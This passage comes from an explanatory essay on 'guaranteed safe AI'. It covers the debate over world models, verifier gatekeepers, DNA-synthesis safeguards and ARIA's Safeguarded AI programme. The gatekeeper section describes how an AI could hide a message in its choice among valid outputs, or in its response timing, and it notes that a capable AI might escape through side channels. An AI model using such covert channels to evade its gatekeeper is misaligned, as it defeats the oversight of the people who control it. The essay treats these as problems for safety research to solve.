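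Hatfield-Dodds replied under her post that it was "risible" to claim that anyone could build models that are both sound and informative enough to be useful. The charger example shows why this is hard. A cautious modeller could allow for all million drivers plugging in at once, but that would add 7 GW of load, and the verifier then couldn't approve any plan, even one in which the AI takes no action.

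The defenders' best answer is to change the system to make it easier to verify. Omohundro, another co-author, argued in the same discussion that engineers already do this, as when chip designers follow rules that keep circuits predictable. Suppose every charger waits for a random time of up to 30 minutes before it starts. Even if all the drivers plug in at midnight, only about 33,000 chargers start in any one minute, which adds 0.23 GW. The proof no longer needs an assumption about what drivers do, but it does need the delays to be independent, because chargers with the same delay would start together.

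This works because the designers control the equipment through which the AI affects the grid, whereas a chatbot's designers can't control what readers do with its answers. Dickson points out that even a genuine photograph can mislead people out of context, so it's hard to say which answers count as misinformation, let alone predict their effects.

Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the limits are theoretical as well as practical, and reports that even simplified forms of "semantic self-verification" are NP-complete. NP-completeness describes the worst case, so it doesn't show that a system designed for verification is hard to verify.

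### The appeal to physics

In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro proposed basing safety proofs on the laws of physics. Dalrymple and colleagues develop this proposal, arguing that although physics is unfinished, its best theories appear to be completely accurate in some domains, and the unsolved problem of quantum gravity seems irrelevant to today's AI systems. If somebody proved that a world model was a sound abstraction of those theories, the specification could also require the system to stay within the domains where those theories hold.

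An abstraction is sound if, whenever the laws of physics can take a system from one state to another, the model allows the transition between its own descriptions of those states. The laws and the model are both mathematical descriptions, so a proof can establish that this condition holds. People would still have to trust the laws of physics and the description of how the system is built, but the laws are among the best-tested claims in science.

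The difficulty is the amount of computation, which Dalrymple and colleagues call immense. Dickson cites a 2022 simulation that covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell with two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated. Measuring a starting state is just as daunting. Google researchers needed 1.4 petabytes to store a map of about a millionth of a human brain, so a whole brain at the same detail would take 1.4 million petabytes.

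Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modeling systems in layers, as scientists do when they treat a fluid as molecules, molecules as atoms, and atoms as particles. Each layer would need a proof that it soundly simplifies the one below. But engineers often measure how a material behaves instead of deriving it from atoms, and a layer based on measurements leaves open what happens under untested conditions.

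Ammann's own example is of this type. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that represented the soft rubber of the bat by three extra springs. The simulation was accurate enough for the robot to beat most people, which shows that a simple model can be useful. But as Ammann acknowledges, nobody had certified how large the model's error could be, so the example doesn't show that such a model can be sound.

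### DNA synthesis

The two sides disagree most concretely about machines that synthesise DNA, which someone could use to make a dangerous virus. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having an AI verify that each sequence's risk of harmful applications is below a conservative bound. Dickson objects that precisely predicting a new virus's effects would require simulating the virus and an entire human body over several years. Hatfield-Dodds says that proving DNA safe for people would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology, and notes that about 40% of the RNA in humans is unknown.

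The defenders reply that proving a much easier property would be enough. Ammann proposes to check whether any protein of a virus could help it enter a human cell, by comparing each viral protein with each protein on the cell's surface, within a patch of membrane about 100 nanometres in radius. With 30 viral proteins and 3,000 human ones, this would mean modelling 90,000 pairs, which is vastly less work than simulating a body. Omohundro says that he and Tegmark had in mind a machine that provably makes only sequences on a list approved by a biosafety board, not one that works out which sequences are safe.

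| Rule for the machine | What somebody has to know | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Make only sequences with a low enough risk of harm | How any sequence can affect people | Needs predictions far beyond the biology that Dickson describes |
| Make nothing that could help a virus enter a human cell | How viral proteins act on cell membranes | Blocks some gene therapies and misses other kinds of harm |
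| Make only approved sequences | Which sequences on the list are safe | Blocks every new sequence until the board approves it |

Dickson's objection is convincing against the broad rule, which Dalrymple and colleagues did propose, but weak against an approved list. A commenter on Dickson's post made a similar complaint, noting that Dalrymple and colleagues also mention machines that provably can't make certain pathogens.

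Ammann's rule is harder to assess. It doesn't cover a sequence that someone inserts directly into human cells with the gene-editing tool CRISPR, which Dickson gives as another way to cause harm. Viral proteins can also work together. The measles virus uses one protein to attach to a cell and another to fuse with it, so checking whether each protein can get the virus in by itself could miss the danger. Ammann then suggests flagging anything that binds to human membrane proteins, which is more cautious but also blocks a larger number of useful sequences. She would allow flagged sequences for which scientists had an antibody ready, but calls the whole plan too hard for current capabilities.

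With an approved list, the question is about a machine rather than about biology, and engineers know how to answer it. But Dickson asks how a buyer can tell that the machine in the laboratory is the one in the proof. Ammann's answer is to combine the proof with cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware, so people would still have to trust the hardware. Dickson thought that users of an online chatbot had no way to check which system they were using. FlashProve has since shown that a provider can prove which model computed a reply, though its prototype is slow and a proof of origin doesn't make the reply harmless.

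### Model errors and fallbacks

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that the world model may be wrong and include this in the guarantee. If it is wrong with probability at most ε in each time step, a policy that is provably safe in the model for *n* steps is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With an ε of 1 in 10,000, the bound is 99% for 100 steps but only 37% for 10,000 steps. At one step per second, 10,000 steps take less than three hours. People also have to estimate ε from past experience, which can be a poor guide when an AI steers the world into unfamiliar states.

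One response is to approve the AI's policy for a short time and shut it down, or switch to a safe mode, unless the verifier approves it again. Dickson considers it a serious limitation that guarantees cover only short periods. Ammann replies that a chain of short guarantees can be enough if there is a reliable backup. In a black-box simplex architecture, a capable controller runs the system while a simpler one stands by. The verifier checks only that the backup could still bring the system to safety if it took over a couple of steps from now. If it couldn't, the backup takes over at once. The backup's ability to recover is therefore an invariant, so the system can run indefinitely with only short proofs.

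For the chargers, the backup could be a program that prevents more chargers from starting. Runtime monitoring can trigger it when the grid behaves differently from the model. But no backup can recall a published document or a released organism, and a monitor may not detect the harm until years later. The approach therefore suits systems that people can return to a safe state quickly.

Hatfield-Dodds calls monitoring an excellent idea but says it would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. This is a fair criticism of the word "guaranteed" but not a reason to reject the design, because the proof assumes that the model is right and the monitor tests that assumption.

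### A gatekeeper for a general-purpose AI

Hatfield-Dodds also argues that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is much too large for verification tools. Ammann largely agrees, but says that the proposal doesn't require verifying the network. The gatekeeper checks the network's output, just as a monitor in a car can check the speed a neural network chooses.

The approach requires outputs with a precise meaning, such as a charging schedule. Ammann doesn't consider it promising for chatbots, because ordinary language is too open-ended for a formal definition of safety. She recommends it for well-understood systems such as electricity grids and supply chains.

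Even a correct schedule could carry a hidden message. If 1,024 schedules satisfy the specification, the AI can convey 10 bits by choosing among them (2¹⁰ = 1,024). Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the solution is unique, so that the AI can only give the answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. A commenter noted that the time the AI takes to answer could also carry information, a type of leak that the seL4 proofs had also left out. Many useful tasks, such as writing a report, can't meet Ammann's requirement because they have no unique solution.

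These restrictions lead to Hatfield-Dodds's main complaint, that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when they argue that the approach is feasible, and about the dangers of general AI when they argue that it is important. There is some truth in this, since Dalrymple and colleagues' examples include household robots, medical diagnosis and stabilising the climate, which are much broader than the uses Ammann recommends. Another commenter asked what fraction of economically valuable work a system with provably sound and unique answers could do, and nobody in the discussion gave a figure.

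Ammann replies that narrow uses can still matter a great deal if they protect power grids, water supplies and software from attack. Omohundro goes further and argues that an AI that accepts only formal problems and returns solutions with proofs can solve any problem people want solved. Hatfield-Dodds considers such a "tool AI" uncompetitive, because explicit software won't match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. He also considers it unstable, since anybody can repeatedly ask the tool what to do next and have a robot carry out its answers. Omohundro accepts that even small models may become dangerous, and concludes that the world's infrastructure has to withstand AI systems that run without a gatekeeper.

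### Proofs as one layer of defence

Quinn Dougherty, who works on formal methods for AI security, agrees with most of Hatfield-Dodds's talk but still thinks the research is worthwhile. In a comment on Ammann's post, he argues that proofs about each module and each connection between modules confine errors to two gaps, one between the world and the model and the other between the world and the specification. He expects the proofs themselves to be straightforward engineering.

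Dougherty therefore treats proofs as one layer of a "Swiss cheese" defence, which relies on the holes in different layers not lining up. He considers "guaranteed safe" a misnomer for such a layer. He wants to harden the software that other safety measures depend on, such as programs for secure remote login, and to let an untrusted AI act only through code that provably meets a specification. He accepts that a sufficiently capable AI might still escape through a side channel. He isn't trying to prove that an AI is correct or has good values.

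This is close to Dickson's hope for verified code in power plants and water treatment works. It also fits the audits of verified systems, where most of the faults were outside the proofs. However, the audits show that the proofs confine errors only if someone has run them in full and correctly stated what they cover.

People also disagree about whether better software security counts as AI safety. One commenter on Ammann's post said it would be welcome but wasn't really an AI safety agenda. Another replied that a plan to use a powerful AI safely fails if somebody steals a copy.

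### ARIA's programme

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder. Dalrymple designed the programme, and Ammann now directs it. ARIA originally planned to build a gatekeeper AI with the kind of quantitative guarantees people expect in nuclear power and passenger aviation.

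Nine teams were working on applications in April 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One Oxford project was on AI agents that coordinate electric cars, heat pumps and batteries on the British grid. Its leader, Thomas Morstyn, said that the lack of rigorous safeguards was the fundamental obstacle to industry adopting such agents. Another team, working on pharmaceutical supply chains, interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of its processes.

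ARIA then changed course twice. In November 2025 it cancelled an £18 million project to develop specialised machine learning for the gatekeeper. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general AI models had improved faster than he expected and would soon have many of the necessary abilities. A team dedicated to developing them therefore seemed much less valuable, and he thought ARIA would more likely than not select none of the applicants.

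ARIA later dropped the planned second phase, on applications to physical systems, and moved its main effort to cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, AI progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. This matters because a gatekeeper protects people only from the AI behind it. In the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann adds that timely international agreement to use gatekeepers had become less likely.

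The programme now pays for an open-source toolkit that lets many AI agents write models, specifications and proofs. According to ARIA, the programme also backs eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. ARIA is still inviting proposals. Teams in this scheme work in eight-week cycles, must state their assumptions about attackers, and hand each verified system to a separate team that tries to break it. The programme runs until the end of 2027.

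In the thesis, Ammann accepts much of the critics' case about specifications. Ammann expects trust to depend more on specifications and assumptions as proofs become easier, and the thesis provides funding for tools that help people examine them. For fields such as climate science and epidemiology, Ammann suggests that the aim may have to shift from correctness to consistency, much as Smith recommended for computer programs in 1985. Ammann leaves open how much AI can help, since that depends on how reliable and well aligned it is.

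ARIA attributed these changes to the speed of AI progress and the politics of gatekeepers, not to a failed world model, so they don't refute the original proposal. But they postpone the test that matters most to the critics. ARIA's descriptions of the programme list tools, models and funded projects, but no AI system in service with a quantitative guarantee about its physical effects. Cybersecurity is the easier case, and there is already some evidence that verification works there. In HACMS, an earlier American programme, verified components, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, among them a helicopter with people on board.

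### Results that would change minds

Several of these disagreements are about facts, so experiments could settle them or at least narrow them.

| Question | Result that would favour the defenders | Result that would favour the critics |
|---|---|---|
| Can a world model be both sound and useful? | A real grid stays inside its model for years while the gatekeeper approves most useful actions | Every model either misses real events or blocks most useful actions |
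| Can AI help people build such models? | AI-assisted models correctly cover new measurements that their builders had not seen | The models pass formal checks but miss effects that experts or experiments then find |
| Do verified components resist capable attackers? | Attacks succeed only by breaking assumptions that the developers had stated | Attackers regularly get in through assumptions that nobody had written down |
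| Is an AI behind a gatekeeper competitive? | Companies choose it for valuable work | Companies bypass it because unrestricted AI does more |

Some of the evidence will take a long time to collect. If a grid behaved in a way its model did not allow on one day in 1,000 on average, observers would still have about a 5% chance of seeing no such day in 3,000 days, or more than eight years. Testing the same model on many grids would be quicker, but only if their failures were independent. Critics could make progress faster by looking for actions that the gatekeeper approves but that cause harm in a test system, since a single example would refute the guarantee. Hatfield-Dodds wrote that he would love to see a demonstration project, even if it meant losing a bet.

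Experiments would not settle other disagreements, such as how much risk is acceptable. A grid operator might accept a one in 1,000 chance of a blackout each year, while Dickson argues that even a small chance of making a dangerous pathogen is too high. Dalrymple and colleagues want societies to set such limits through collective deliberation. People would have to decide who takes part before anyone could write those limits into a specification.
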